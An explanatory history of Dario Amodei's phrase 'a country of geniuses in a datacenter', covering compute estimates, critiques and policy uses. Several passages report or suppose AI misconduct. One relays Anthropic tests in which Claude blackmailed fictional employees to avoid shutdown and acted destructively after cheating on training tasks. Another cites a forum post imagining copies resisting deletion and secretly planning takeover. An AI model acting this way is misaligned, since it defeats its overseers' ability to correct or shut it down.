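# "A country of geniuses in a datacenter": the history of Dario Amodei's phrase

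## October 2024: what the phrase meant in the original essay

The phrase "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" comes from Dario Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, where it describes millions of copies of an AI model running at once, each smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. Amodei, who trained in biophysics, is chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and which he founded in 2021 with other former OpenAI employees. The essay's title borrows from a 1967 poem by Richard Brautigan about a world in which machines look after people. Some readers take the poem as sincere and others as ironic.

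Amodei wrote that his habit of talking about risks had led people to think he was a pessimist, and that he wanted to describe what the world might look like if everything went right. The essay covers health, neuroscience, poverty, government and work. He had mostly avoided discussing such a future until then, partly because AI companies that praise their own technology sound like propagandists. He also thought that talk of uploaded minds and space travel made readers take the whole topic less seriously. For much the same reason, he disliked the term AGI (artificial general intelligence, the usual name for AI that matches people at all kinds of mental work), which he found imprecise and full of hype. He wrote "powerful AI" instead. The essay's forecasts concern the 5 to 10 years after powerful AI arrives, so he had to define what would count as powerful AI.

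### The six properties

Amodei had in mind something close in form to the large language models of 2024, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, though perhaps with a different design or several models working together. Amodei gave it six properties:

1. It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, such as biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. It can prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels and build difficult software from nothing.
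2. It has every interface that a person working remotely has: text, audio, video, mouse, keyboard and internet access. Through these it can order materials, direct experiments or give people instructions, with more skill than the most capable humans.
3. It accepts tasks that take hours, days or weeks and goes off to do them alone, as a good employee would, asking for clarification when it needs to.
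4. It has no body, but it can operate existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. In theory it could design new ones for its own use.
5. The hardware that trained it can run millions of copies, each of which takes in information and acts at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. A copy, or instance, is one running session of the trained model.
6. The copies can work independently on unrelated tasks, or together in the way that people collaborate, perhaps with some groups of them specially trained for particular work.

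One copy with the first four properties would be an exceptional remote employee and could fairly be called a genius. The word "country" adds number, speed and division of labor. A country has enough people to work on malaria, battery chemistry and tax law at the same time, and enough specialists to divide up the work on each.

Amodei based the speed figure on how fast AI systems of the time could read and write. In a footnote, he explained that they could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in perhaps 20 seconds, which is 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Larger models tend to run slower, but better chips tend to speed them up, and he thought the two effects had roughly canceled out so far. The figure doesn't measure how quickly a copy would finish a research project, which he noted might be held back by slow software or the physical world.

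### Why one cluster can run so many copies

Whoever has trained one model has enough computing power to run a million copies of it, because training takes vastly more computation than running a single copy. During training a model processes trillions of tokens (word pieces, each about three quarters of an English word), while a running copy produces a handful per second.

The usual rule of thumb comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), which Amodei co-authored. A model with N parameters, the numbers that training sets, needs about 2N arithmetic operations to process one token, because each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how to adjust every parameter and takes about 4N more operations, so each training token takes about 6N in total. *Closing the Loop* (2026),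 a study of models that pass each token through the same layers several times, still uses both figures as the usual approximation.

Training on D tokens therefore takes 6 × N × D operations, and generating T tokens takes 2 × N × T. If the same cluster runs for the same length of time at the same rate, the two totals are equal and T = 3D, so the cluster can generate three times as many tokens as it trained on. This ratio doesn't depend on the model's size, because a bigger model needs a bigger cluster to train it, and that cluster is then available to run it.

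With illustrative figures, which do not describe any actual Anthropic model, the sum goes like this:

- The model trains on 15 trillion tokens over 100 days. In another 100 days the cluster can generate 45 trillion.
- A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so the cluster generates about 5.2 million tokens a second.
- At 10 tokens a second each, that is enough for some 520,000 copies.

Both the 100 days and the 10 tokens a second have some precedent. *Counting AGIs*, a November 2024 post on the forum LessWrong that set out to test estimates like Amodei's, treats 100 days as a common length for a training run. It takes the rate of 10 tokens a second from the researcher Tom Davidson, who meant it as a generous allowance for everything a person thinks, says and writes. People type little more than one token a second and read about five. Davidson had used a similar method to calculate that OpenAI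 could run around 300,000 copies of GPT-4.

Half a million is a little short of "millions". On the same assumptions, a million copies would require about 29 trillion training tokens. Amodei did not explain how he arrived at "millions", except to say that it matched the cluster sizes people were projecting for about 2027.

The cluster's total output is fixed at 5.2 million tokens a second, so if each copy runs twice as fast, the cluster can run only half as many. A copy that writes a 500-word page in 20 seconds, in line with Amodei's footnote, uses about 33 tokens a second, and the cluster has room for roughly 156,000 copies at that speed.

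The estimate also leaves out much about how real hardware performs. Chips train models efficiently because they can process many tokens of a text at once. A model writing an answer has to produce its tokens one after another, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes is typically much slower. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, assumes in its October 2025 analysis *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* that chips running models achieve only 5 to 30% of their theoretical capacity.

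The 2N rule also leaves out the work of looking back over earlier text, which matters for long tasks. Kaplan and colleagues could safely neglect it because most of their models processed only 1,024 tokens at a time. By their formula, looking back takes as much computation as everything else once the number of tokens is about 12 times the model's width, which is how many numbers it uses to represent each token. For a width of 10,000 this happens at 120,000 tokens, and a copy that works on one problem for weeks could easily accumulate more. Accounting for other omissions would raise the answer. Engineers can generate text more efficiently, for example by storing the parameters at lower precision, and a large company owns more chips than any one training run uses.

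The number of tokens that amount to a person's work matters more than any of this. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5 was producing around 19 trillion tokens a day, and converted this into "digital workers" for the tasks that the model could already do. If a worker is someone who thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours, that is 80 million workers. Epoch then based the conversion on how many tokens GPT-5 spends on software tasks that take people a known time, which lowered the estimate to between 2.4 and 24 million. An older method, which divides the available computation by a guess at how much computation the human brain performs, gives about 100,000.

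Epoch AI estimated 7 million, with a 90% range from 400,000 to around 300 million. *Counting AGIs* gave a similar range, from tens of thousands to hundreds of millions. Amodei's "millions" falls within both ranges, but they are so wide that this is only weak support for his figure.

### From copies to people

One million copies working at 10 times human speed would do the work of 10 million people. At 100 times human speed, they would do the work of 100 million, which is not far below the 135 million full-time workers in the United States in 2024. *Counting AGIs* would allow a further factor of three because copies do not sleep. Amodei did not do this calculation in the 2024 essay, though his *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, describes a country of 50 million.

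The sum may count speed twice, since a copy producing 10 tokens a second already writes eight or nine times as fast as a person types. It can also mislead by treating speed and the number of copies as interchangeable. A mind that runs 100 times as fast can get through a year's chain of reasoning in under four days, but a hundred people at ordinary speed cannot, because each step depends on the one before.

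Another assumption is that twice the workers produce twice the results. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) explicitly assumes that research effort grows in line with the number of AI researchers. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) calculate that a single leading developer's computing power could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, once AI reaches expert level at something like today's running costs. But they also explain why AI research might not speed up to match. Extra researchers duplicate one another's work or cannot find a way to split it up, experiments compete for computing power, and a training run can take three months or more regardless of the number of researchers. A million copies of one model are also likely to share its blind spots, unlike a million different people.

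### The limits Amodei put on the image

Amodei rejected the idea that a country of geniuses would transform everything at once, with superior intelligence building on itself and solving every scientific and practical problem within seconds or days. He pointed out that someone would still have to build the hardware and run the experiments, and wrote that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust". He found it equally implausible that better-than-human intelligence would add very little because data or social habits limit progress. He credited the economist Tyler Cowen and the writer Matt Yglesias with raising that worry seriously, but answered that he could think of hundreds of problems on which a large group of very smart people would make much faster progress.

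To find a middle position, Amodei borrowed the idea of marginal returns from economics. An air force with no spare planes gains little by hiring more pilots. Similarly, the marginal returns to intelligence are how much faster a task goes when more intelligence is applied and everything else stays the same. Amodei named five things that can run short when intelligence is plentiful.

- The outside world has its own speed. Cells grow and animals age at a fixed rate, and many experiments have to follow one another.
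- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of clever theories and too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict. Even an enormous increase in computing power lets one see only slightly further ahead.
- People impose constraints, through laws, clinical trial rules, habits and the behavior of governments.
- Physical laws are absolute. Nothing travels faster than light, and computation needs a minimum of energy.

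Most of these limits loosen with time. A clever enough researcher might replace an animal experiment with one in a dish, or design a larger particle accelerator. Amodei therefore expected the limits to constrain AI heavily at first, then less as it found ways around them. He applied the same reasoning to AI that builds better AI. He thought this would probably happen but would matter less than many people imagine, because other limits would still restrict what the smarter systems could do in the rest of science.

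Amodei's fullest example is biology. He asked readers to picture a virtual biologist that designs experiments and has robots or people carry them out, and he complained that most skeptics pictured only a tool for analyzing data. He estimated that more than half of all progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things. Examples include CRISPR, a method of editing genes, and mRNA vaccines. He guessed that powerful AI could increase the rate of such discoveries at least tenfold.

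Amodei had three reasons for thinking that talent limits these discoveries. The same few people tend to make them repeatedly. Many could have come years sooner. Biologists, for example, knew of CRISPR in bacteria from the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that they could edit genes with it. And successful projects were often small ones that nobody had thought promising. These reasons are suggestive but not conclusive. A few people would also make most of the discoveries if a few laboratories had most of the money and equipment, and missed opportunities are much easier to spot afterwards.

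A tenfold speed-up over 5 to 10 years would produce 50 to 100 years of progress, which Amodei called the "compressed 21st century". He expected it to eliminate most cancer and perhaps double the human lifespan. He was very skeptical that 100 years of progress could fit into one, because too many experiments would have to work the first time. He did not think clinical trials would prevent the speed-up, since much of the delay comes from testing drugs that barely work, and regulators had approved the COVID mRNA vaccines in nine months. He was less confident about progress outside science. He expected human constraints to limit economic growth in poor countries more than they limited science, and he saw no strong reason to think that AI would favor democracy or peace.

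Amodei wrote little in the essay about when powerful AI would arrive. He thought it "could come as early as 2026" but could also take much longer, and he set the question aside. He used the early date once more, after his list of medical advances, when he asked readers to imagine a world that had achieved all of them in 7 to 12 years. That range adds the two years until 2026 to the 5 to 10 years he expected the advances to take, and he called it an aggressive timeline.

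## Late 2024 and 2025: a dated forecast, and the first parodies and objections

Amodei's essay gave only an earliest date for powerful AI, but four months later he added a latest date. After the AI Action Summit in Paris, a meeting of governments and AI companies in February 2025, Anthropic published a statement in which he compared the coming systems to "an entirely new state" of highly intelligent people appearing on the world stage. He expected such systems "possibly by 2026 or 2027" and almost certainly by 2030.

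In the essay, the country was mostly a workforce that people could set to work on cancer or poverty. The comparison to a new state also made it a power that other governments would have to deal with, and Amodei used it to argue that democracies should govern the supply of AI chips and stay ahead of authoritarian countries. He used the phrase again when discussing jobs, where he thought such a country could bring the largest change to the global labor market in history.

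In March 2025, Amodei gave his reasons for the dates in *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, an interview before an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign policy think tank. In 2019, he said, language models could barely write a coherent paragraph. He and some colleagues had noticed that models got better at all kinds of tasks when they had more data and computing power, and had predicted that within five years people would talk to them and use them to write code. He argued that the same trends would produce models as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners in another two, three or maybe four years, or between 2027 and 2029. He called the country of geniuses an "evocative phrase" and explained it as "a country of genius remote workers". In his October essay, the models took on tasks lasting up to weeks, and now he mentioned tasks lasting months.

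He put his confidence at 70 or 80%, and said that if the technology stalled, people might spend the next ten years laughing at him. The other 20 or 30% was his allowance for progress stopping immediately or within a few months. If that happened, AI would presumably not reach Nobel level by 2030 either, which is hard to reconcile with "almost certainly" by that year.

The argument from trends also has a gap, because Kaplan and colleagues measured how much better a model gets at predicting text as it grows, but not how good its predictions must be for it to match the ability of a Nobel Prize winner. The forecast of two to four years was Amodei's judgment, although he could point to similar earlier predictions that had come true.

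### In the White House submission and in "AI 2027"

Anthropic (2025) used the phrase twice in a submission to the White House dated March 6, answering a request for ideas for the government's AI Action Plan. The company used it once to explain powerful AI, which it wrote "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027", and once to introduce its proposals for monitoring the economy.

The definition in the submission includes four of the essay's six properties. It covers intelligence, computer interfaces, long tasks and control of physical equipment, but omits the millions of copies, their speed and their ability to divide up work. It therefore describes a single genius, although Anthropic called it a country. Anthropic also lowered the standard slightly, from smarter than a Nobel Prize winner to "matching or exceeding" one, and left out the ability to write extremely good novels. Mentioning the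 copies would have helped Anthropic's case, because it was also asking for 50 gigawatts of new electrical power for AI by 2027, partly to run models after training.

The forecast became firmer in the summary on Anthropic's website, where the company wrote that "we expect" powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. It credited this to *Machines of Loving Grace*, but the essay had given only an earliest possible date. The full submission also contains a more cautious forecast, that powerful AI will arrive during the Trump administration, whose term ends in January 2029.

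In April 2025 the phrase appeared in *AI 2027*, a fictional month-by-month scenario about an invented American company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems gradually take over its research. The June 2027 entry opens with the statement that OpenBrain now has a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

This country is smaller than Amodei's and works mainly on AI research. OpenBrain uses 6% of its computing power to run 250,000 copies of a model called Agent-3, which write and test code, and another 25% for experiments. Together they make a year's worth of improvements to algorithms every month. Overall AI progress is only about five times as fast as normal, because half of it used to come from adding computing power, and the copies cannot make chips arrive any sooner. Without its human researchers, OpenBrain's research would slow by half, because the best of them still have some research taste, a sense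 of which experiments are worth running, that the models have trouble learning. Agent-3 also falls short of Amodei's first property, since in machine learning, its specialty, it is smarter than most people but not everyone.

The scenario's authors were less sure of 2027 than its title suggests. They considered it one of the most likely years for a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding work that the best engineer at an AI company does, only faster and more cheaply. A most likely year can be well before the median, the date by which the event is as likely as not to have happened. One author's median was 2030 when the scenario came out, and in July 2025 the authors pushed back their forecast's median by a year and a half.

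### The first replies, in October 2024

Objections began before Amodei gave any of these dates. Benjamin Riley (2024) replied to the essay on October 14 with *Techno-optimism as digital eugenics*, published in his newsletter Cognitive Resonance. Much of the piece is mockery, and Riley says he was laughing maniacally from about the point where Amodei suggests that people might live as long as they want. But he also makes two arguments.

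In one objection, Riley pointed out that the models of the time still struggled with simple counting and grammar, and concluded that powerful AI belonged to "the world of pure imagination". But AI systems solved famous open problems in mathematics in 2026, so counting errors were a poor guide to what later models could do. They were better evidence that AI's abilities are uneven, which makes it hard to show with any one kind of test that a system is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner.

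Riley also criticized the idea of marginal returns to intelligence. He called it a capitalistic understanding of intellectual work, since it treats thinking as an input like land or machinery. He noted too that Amodei ran quickly through the constraints and then spent about 10,000 words on the benefits. Part of this criticism is misplaced, because Amodei introduced marginal returns to explain why intelligence alone would not be enough, a point Riley might have welcomed. But Amodei does treat intelligence as a single quantity that a task can use more or less of. He also lists laws and habits among the things that slow progress, though they are often how people decide what kind of progress they want, and that objection would hold even if an AI proved a hard theorem.

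Riley also wrote that powerful AI would "replicate itself", but in the essay the developer runs the copies, which do not multiply on their own.

*Dario Amodei's "Machines of Loving Grace" sound incredibly dangerous, for Humans*, a post on GreaterWrong, a mirror of the forum LessWrong, questions whether the copies would do as they were told. The author changes the phrase to a "continent of PhD-level intelligences" and asks how these minds would react to learning that they lived in a datacenter run by less intelligent beings. They might refuse to work only on what people assigned them, try to extend their own lives, or take over the datacenter. As an analogy, the author imagines humanity learning that the Earth is itself inside such a datacenter. Some people would obey for fear of deletion, while others would secretly plan to take over the world outside, perhaps by operating robots there.

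The comparison assumes the copies have human motives. People want to survive and resent being owned because of how they evolved and grew up, while a model has only the tendencies that training happened to give it. But in his Paris statement, Amodei cited Anthropic research showing that models can deceive their users and pursue goals in unintended ways unless developers train them very carefully, so the author's question is reasonable even without the analogy. The post also raises a simpler danger, that someone with bad intentions might capture the datacenter and put the copies to work, which could happen even if every copy were perfectly obedient.

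### Thomas Wolf's "yes-men on servers"

The best-documented parody came from Thomas Wolf, in *The Einstein AI model*, an essay of March 2025. Wolf is a co-founder of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. He admired *Machines of Loving Grace* on first reading and found much of it wishful thinking on the second. If current trends continued, he wrote, AI would give the world "a country of yes-men on servers". His argument runs as follows:

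1. Schools reward students for answering questions whose answers the teacher already knows. Wolf was a straight-A student who could predict what would be in an exam. As a PhD student he discovered that he was a mediocre researcher, who could invent nothing except fairly useless variations on known theories.
2. Great scientists are not just better versions of good students. They ask questions that nobody has thought of or dared to ask, as Copernicus did when he proposed, against all the knowledge of his time, that the Earth might go around the Sun.
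3. Breakthroughs of this kind happen once or twice a year and account for most scientific progress. Here Wolf agrees with Amodei.
4. AI companies train their models to be obedient assistants. They measure progress with tests such as Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath, which consist of very hard questions with known answers.
5. More of the same will therefore produce better students. They will fill in gaps between the things that people already know, and will not overturn any of them.

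Wolf misremembered the phrase as a "country of Einsteins sitting in a data center", due in a year or two. The technology writer M.G. Siegler then attributed the Einsteins to Amodei in *Artificial Iconoclasts*. The error makes Wolf's case look stronger than it is. Einstein's name suggests someone who overturns physics, but one of the feats Amodei listed for his geniuses was proving unsolved theorems, which means answering questions other people have asked.

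Amodei and Wolf both used CRISPR as an example, but they disagreed about why biologists took 25 years to see that it could be used to edit genes. Amodei blamed a shortage of talent. Wolf thought the delay came from nobody asking whether a bacterial immune system might be good for something completely different. Deciding between these explanations would require knowing how many capable people looked closely at CRISPR in those years without asking that question.

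Wolf's evidence about people is thin. He lists scientists and inventors who struggled at school, but we can't tell from such a list how many others did well. Einstein is on it for failing the entrance exam to ETH Zurich, but he was 16 at the time, about two years younger than the usual candidate, and did very well in mathematics and physics.

The word "yes-men" also combines two complaints, that models flatter their users and that they never contradict what they have learned. A model could have either fault without the other. For example, it could flatter its users and still find an original proof.

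The core of the argument is harder to dismiss, partly because Wolf anticipated the obvious counterexamples. In a postscript he discussed "move 37", a move by Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo that astonished professional Go players in 2016. He considered it a straight-A answer to a question defined by the rules of the game. He expected AI soon to write a mathematical proof more elegant than those of the best mathematicians, but said this would not count as an achievement on Einstein's level either. Inventing Go would count, as would connecting unrelated fields of mathematics and so opening up a new one. Fortune (2025) reported that he was still making the comparison with inventing Go in June 2025.

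The proofs of 2026 solved problems that mathematicians had posed, so they fit Wolf's prediction and do not refute his main claim. Judging whether AI can also find the questions requires separate evidence. Wolf suggested testing a model on a recent discovery absent from its training data, to see whether it would start to ask the right questions. He admitted this would be difficult, because developers train most models on nearly everything people have written.

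Wolf could be right about AI and Amodei could still be right about the compressed 21st century, because scientists could ask the questions and leave the answers to the machines. How much that would speed up research depends on how often breakthroughs are held up by the lack of the right question rather than by the years of work needed to answer it, and neither essay settles this.

### Yann LeCun's "complete BS"

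The same month, Yann LeCun was blunter in an interview with Alex Kantrowitz, in the Big Technology Podcast episode *Why Can't AI Make Its Own Discoveries?*. LeCun, a winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, was then chief AI scientist at Meta. Kantrowitz read him a passage from Wolf's essay and asked whether language models could learn to question what everyone believes. LeCun said they could not in their current form. Later in the interview he said that simply making language models larger would never lead to human-level AI, certainly not within two years, and that the idea of a country of geniuses in a datacenter was "complete BS".

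He explained his view on the Big Technology Podcast by distinguishing three skills: remembering known answers, solving new problems, and working out which problems are worth solving. He thought that language models were very good at remembering, bad at solving anything new, and worse at choosing problems. He described them as systems with gigantic memories that could not invent solutions, even though using one might feel like having a PhD sitting next to you. He expected AI to acquire the other two skills eventually, with a different design.

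LeCun had a technical reason for this. He said that reasoning means searching through possible solutions until one works, and that people do this with a mental model of the situation. A person can imagine a cube turning through 90 degrees and see, without using words, that it will look the same. A language model has no such search built in. Engineers can add one by having the model write many answers and a second system choose among them, but LeCun compared this to writing a program by generating instructions more or less at random and checking which version runs.

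The proofs of 2026 refute what LeCun said about new problems. No system could have retrieved the solution to a famous open problem, because no one had written one. LeCun might reply that the AI of 2026 is more than a plain language model, and he did allow that a future system could include one. But when Kantrowitz asked him about models that reason step by step, LeCun answered that this was "very limited" and not real reasoning. His comparison with random programming is about efficiency, and an inefficient search can still find something new, especially in mathematics, where a computer can check every step of a formal proof.

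His other claims have held up better or are still open. The two years end in March 2027. He may be right that machines need something like a mental model to plan in the physical world, and mathematical proofs don't test that claim. He shares Wolf's doubts about whether AI can choose good problems.

LeCun has kept to his position since. He left Meta to start AMI Labs, which builds "world models", systems that predict the results of actions from video, sound and other data. In April 2026, Brown University (2026) reported, he called the AI industry's assumption that language models will reach human-level intelligence "complete BS" and said the industry had staked hundreds of billions of dollars on it. By then he had a financial interest in the alternative, since AMI Labs had raised over $1 billion to pursue it. He had been less critical of the spending in 2025, when he told Kantrowitz that Meta's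 datacenters would be useful for serving a billion users even without a breakthrough. At VivaTech, a technology fair in Paris, he said only that there would be no country of geniuses "next year", according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, which describes the phrase as Amodei's most famous.

### Jokes

Jokes about the phrase would most likely appear on AI Twitter, the loose community of researchers, company staff and commentators who discuss AI on X, but few can be traced to a named author and a date. The clearest case is Wolf's essay, because he also posted it on X, according to Slashdot's *AI Isn't Creating New Knowledge, Hugging Face Co-Founder Says*.

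An earlier joke comes from the discussion site MetaFilter, where a user shared the essay on October 24, 2024 and quoted the phrase. The thread's title, *GSV Hopelessly Optimistic But Still Right*, imitates the spaceship names in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, which Amodei discusses at the end of the essay.

Developers also joked when Claude stopped working for about half an hour on September 10, 2025. Slashdot's *Developers Joke About 'Coding Like Cavemen' As AI Service Suffers Major Outage* highlighted a line about how much they had come to rely on Claude, which did not mention geniuses. The outage does show that, unlike a country's population, all the copies of a model can be stopped at once by a single fault.

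## January to June 2026: the country taken literally

On January 26, 2026, Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of about 20,000 words. He asked readers to imagine that the country of geniuses was an actual country, and that they had to protect their own country from it. In 2024 he had described the benefits of powerful AI if everything went right, and the new essay was about the dangers on the way there. Its title comes from the film *Contact*, in which an astronomer wants to ask aliens how they survived their "technological adolescence". Amodei repeated his six-part definition of powerful AI from 2024 and thought it might be one to two years away, or considerably further.

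### The thought experiment

Amodei asked readers to imagine that a country of fifty million people appears somewhere in the world in about 2027, all of them much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, statesman or technologist. He cast the reader as the national security adviser of a major state, who has to report on the new country. He expected a competent report to call it the gravest national security threat in a century, and perhaps in history.

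He did not explain the figure of 50 million, and his figures for speed don't agree. He wrote in the same sentence that AI systems can operate hundreds of times faster than people and that the country could take ten cognitive actions for each one of ours. Ten is at the bottom of the range in his 2024 definition, and "hundreds" is above the top. The country would do as much work as 500 million people at ten times human speed, or 15 billion at 300 times. Amodei gave no reason for using the lower number, but he may have chosen it to allow for the time that copies spend waiting for slow software and experiments.

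Amodei admitted that the analogy is imperfect, because the geniuses' motives could range from completely obedient to strange and alien. An adviser would normally judge a new state by its history, its leaders and what its people want, but this country offers no such evidence. In his list of five worries, Amodei gets around the problem by assuming different motives in turn.

Amodei began with the possibility that the country has aims of its own. If it chose to take over the world, he thought, it would have a fairly good chance. Its inhabitants have no bodies, but they could control existing robots and self-driving cars, or pay people to act for them. He rejected both the view that AI can't turn on people because companies train it to obey and the view that training will inevitably make it seek power. As evidence, he cited strange results from Anthropic's own tests. When researchers told Claude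 that they were going to shut it down, it sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees who controlled the switch. After it cheated on training tasks despite being told not to, it behaved destructively in other ways, as if it had concluded that it was a bad person.

The image of a country understates this danger in one way. In a real country, some people will resist or expose a bad plan, but copies of one model share whatever flaws its training left in them. Amodei added that AI companies use similar training methods, so rival systems might fail in the same way and could not be relied on to keep each other in check.

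Amodei next assumed that the country follows orders, which would make it "a country of mercenaries" that terrorists could hire. He feared biological weapons most. He argued that the few people able to make one usually have careers, stable lives and little wish to kill at random, while people who have that wish usually lack the skill. An AI genius could walk an unskilled person through the work over weeks or months. Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested that models might already be doubling or tripling the chance of success in several relevant areas. The best objection Amodei knew of was that most such people would not have the patience. He agreed that an attack might not come as soon as it was possible, but thought this was flimsy protection, since an attack only has to happen once. The number of geniuses matters less here than in his other worries, because an attacker needs only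 one.

An obedient country could also help its owner seize power. Amodei imagined armies of autonomous drones, surveillance that could list everyone who disagreed with the government, propaganda tailored to each person, and a "virtual Bismarck" giving strategic advice. Soldiers and officials sometimes refuse orders, which limits what a dictator can do, and obedient copies would remove that limit. He worried most about the Chinese Communist Party, then democracies with advanced AI, then other undemocratic states with large datacenters, and then AI companies, which he found "somewhat awkward" to admit as the head of one. He wasn't sure nuclear weapons would deter such a country, since it might find ways to locate submarines or disable the satellites that detect launches.

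Even a peaceful country could do economic harm by being too good at its work. Amodei had predicted in 2025 that AI could displace half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years. Farm workers who lost their jobs to machines could move to factories, but a country of geniuses would be good at the new jobs as well as the old ones. The problem would also be worse than with fifty million real people, who would spend their wages and so create work for others, because what the copies earn goes to the companies that own them. Amodei thought AI and related companies might take in $3 trillion a year and produce personal fortunes in the trillions.

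His last worry was the indirect effects of so much progress in so little time. He mentioned efforts to increase human intelligence that also make people unstable, AI systems that invent religions or tell people what to do at every moment, and the loss of a sense of purpose. These problems depend on how fast the country works and could arise even if it were benign.

### The phrase in the press

Quartz counted 12 uses of "country of geniuses in a datacenter" in the essay. Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, which had received the text before publication, summarized the thought experiment under the label "AI with nation-state power". Fortune (2026) reported a "tremendous amount of buzz" on social media and noted that Amodei had been warning of catastrophic risks for years.

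Another Fortune article, *Country of geniuses in a data center* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), changed the meaning in its headline, which attributes to Amodei the prediction that "every AI cluster will have the brainpower of 50 million Nobel Prize winners". In his essay, Amodei had asked readers to suppose that one such country appeared. He had not predicted its population or said that every cluster would contain one. The article's text is closer to the essay, since it presents the 50 million as something to "imagine".

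### Odds, dates and the cost of being a year early

In an early 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei why he thought the technology was one year away and not ten. Amodei put the chance of a country of geniuses within ten years at 90%. Half of his remaining doubt was about disasters, such as an invasion of Taiwan that destroyed the chip factories. The other half was about tasks whose results are hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars, writing a novel or making a discovery on the scale of CRISPR. Developers can automatically reward a model for code that works, but not for a good novel. He also had a hunch, "more like a 50/50 thing", that the country would arrive in one to three years.

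The 90% figure is more cautious than his 2025 Paris statement, in which he was almost certain that powerful AI would arrive by 2030. But he also told Patel that he had "very high conviction" it would come within a few years. He misremembered his first essay as forecasting 2026 or perhaps 2027, but it had given 2026 only as the earliest date. He was sure the country did not exist yet, because everyone in Washington would know if it did.

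Patel asked why Anthropic was not buying as much computing power as it could, if its chief executive believed all this. Amodei answered that a company has to reserve datacenters one or two years ahead. Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year and was running at about $10 billion a year at the start of 2026. If that growth continued, revenue would reach $100 billion by the end of 2026 and $1 trillion by the end of 2027. But if Anthropic committed itself to $1 trillion a year of computing power and revenue came to only $800 billion, he said, it would go bankrupt. After such a commitment, a delay in the arrival of the country of geniuses from mid-2027 to mid-2028 would be enough to ruin the company.

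Revenue might also come late even if the geniuses arrived on time. New drugs need trials and factories, and large companies need approval from their lawyers and security staff before they adopt anything. Amodei thought trillions in revenue might come one or two years after the geniuses, or at a stretch five. Patel replied that actual geniuses could start their own companies instead of waiting for customers, and that he would happily buy $5 trillion of computing power to run them. He suspected he and Amodei meant different things by the phrase. Amodei said the industry as a whole was on course for spending of that order. It was building perhaps 10 to 15 gigawatts in 2026 and tripling this each year, so its spending would reach multiple trillions of dollars a year by 2028 or 2029.

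Amodei's caution is consistent with 50/50 odds, but it also means he would not stake his company on the date he was giving to governments. This is not necessarily hypocritical, because a company may not survive paying for the country two years early, whereas a government that prepares that early wastes some effort.

Patel also asked why China and America should not both have such a country. Amodei gave two reasons. First, two rival countries of geniuses might be less stable than two nuclear powers. Nuclear powers know what a war would do to them, but if nobody knows which AI would win, both sides might put their own chances at 90% and fight. Second, a government could use AI to make its rule almost impossible to overthrow, and the world might split into a free half and a totalitarian half. Patel objected that trade with China since the 1970s had made more than a billion people better off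 and had been the right choice, even though it had not made their government democratic. Amodei was willing to sell China cures for diseases, but not chips or datacenters. He expected other countries to catch up eventually and wanted democracies to have more leverage when they negotiated the rules.

### One hundred million geniuses and a three-year lead

By June, Amodei had doubled the virtual country's population to 100 million. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he specified the work of 50 million of them, with 10 million each on military strategy, making drones, weapons research, gathering and analyzing intelligence, and general science. Forty million of these would serve the military or the intelligence services, whereas his main example in 2024 had been a virtual biologist.

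He then wrote that a nation with powerful AI, facing one three years behind, could be like World War II Marines facing "an army of medieval swordsmen". That gap is much larger than his earlier forecast implies. The Middle Ages ended more than four centuries before World War II. In the compressed 21st century he had forecast, science moves about ten times as fast as normal, so a three-year lead would be worth about 30 years of progress. A lead of that size is still enough to decide a war, since it is roughly the difference between the armies of 1914 and 1944.

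Amodei concluded that democracies should form a coalition and put countries that stay outside at a disadvantage. Members would share chips and chip-making equipment with each other and deny them to adversaries. They would defend each other with AI-powered drones and cyberdefenses, agree on safety rules, and speed up the approval of each other's medicines. They would also have to renounce AI-powered repression at home. Less democratic countries could join later if they met these standards, and ideally the whole world would join.

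### Does a better model win wars?

In *The Race to What?*, Stefan Bauschard (2026), who writes a newsletter on education and AI, argues that Amodei leaves out most of the steps between having a better model and defeating another country. He was replying to a later essay by Amodei, but the objection applies equally to the one from June. He asks what a country should lead in. America might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problem while China has AI in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. A lead matters only if it lets one side do something the other can't counter and lasts beyond the next release. Drones need minerals, factories, energy and trained soldiers as well as AI.

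Amodei's 2024 example of an air force short of planes supports a similar point. Ten million geniuses assigned to making drones would also be limited by a shortage of factories, although they might design better drones. His most convincing route from intelligence to power is through software attacks, which need few factories. He suggested to Patel that AI might become capable enough to make every computer system transparent to whoever has it, unless the other side has an equivalent defense.

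In May 2026, Anthropic published a paper with two scenarios for 2028, one with a large American lead and one with China close behind. The company wrote that a government could field a new military capability in weeks. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, responded in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He doubts that armies can adopt AI so quickly. His research found that electricity took decades to transform armies, mainly by improving communications, transport and logistics. He also found that China is slow to spread new technology through its economy. Its businesses, for example, use cloud computing at half the American rate.

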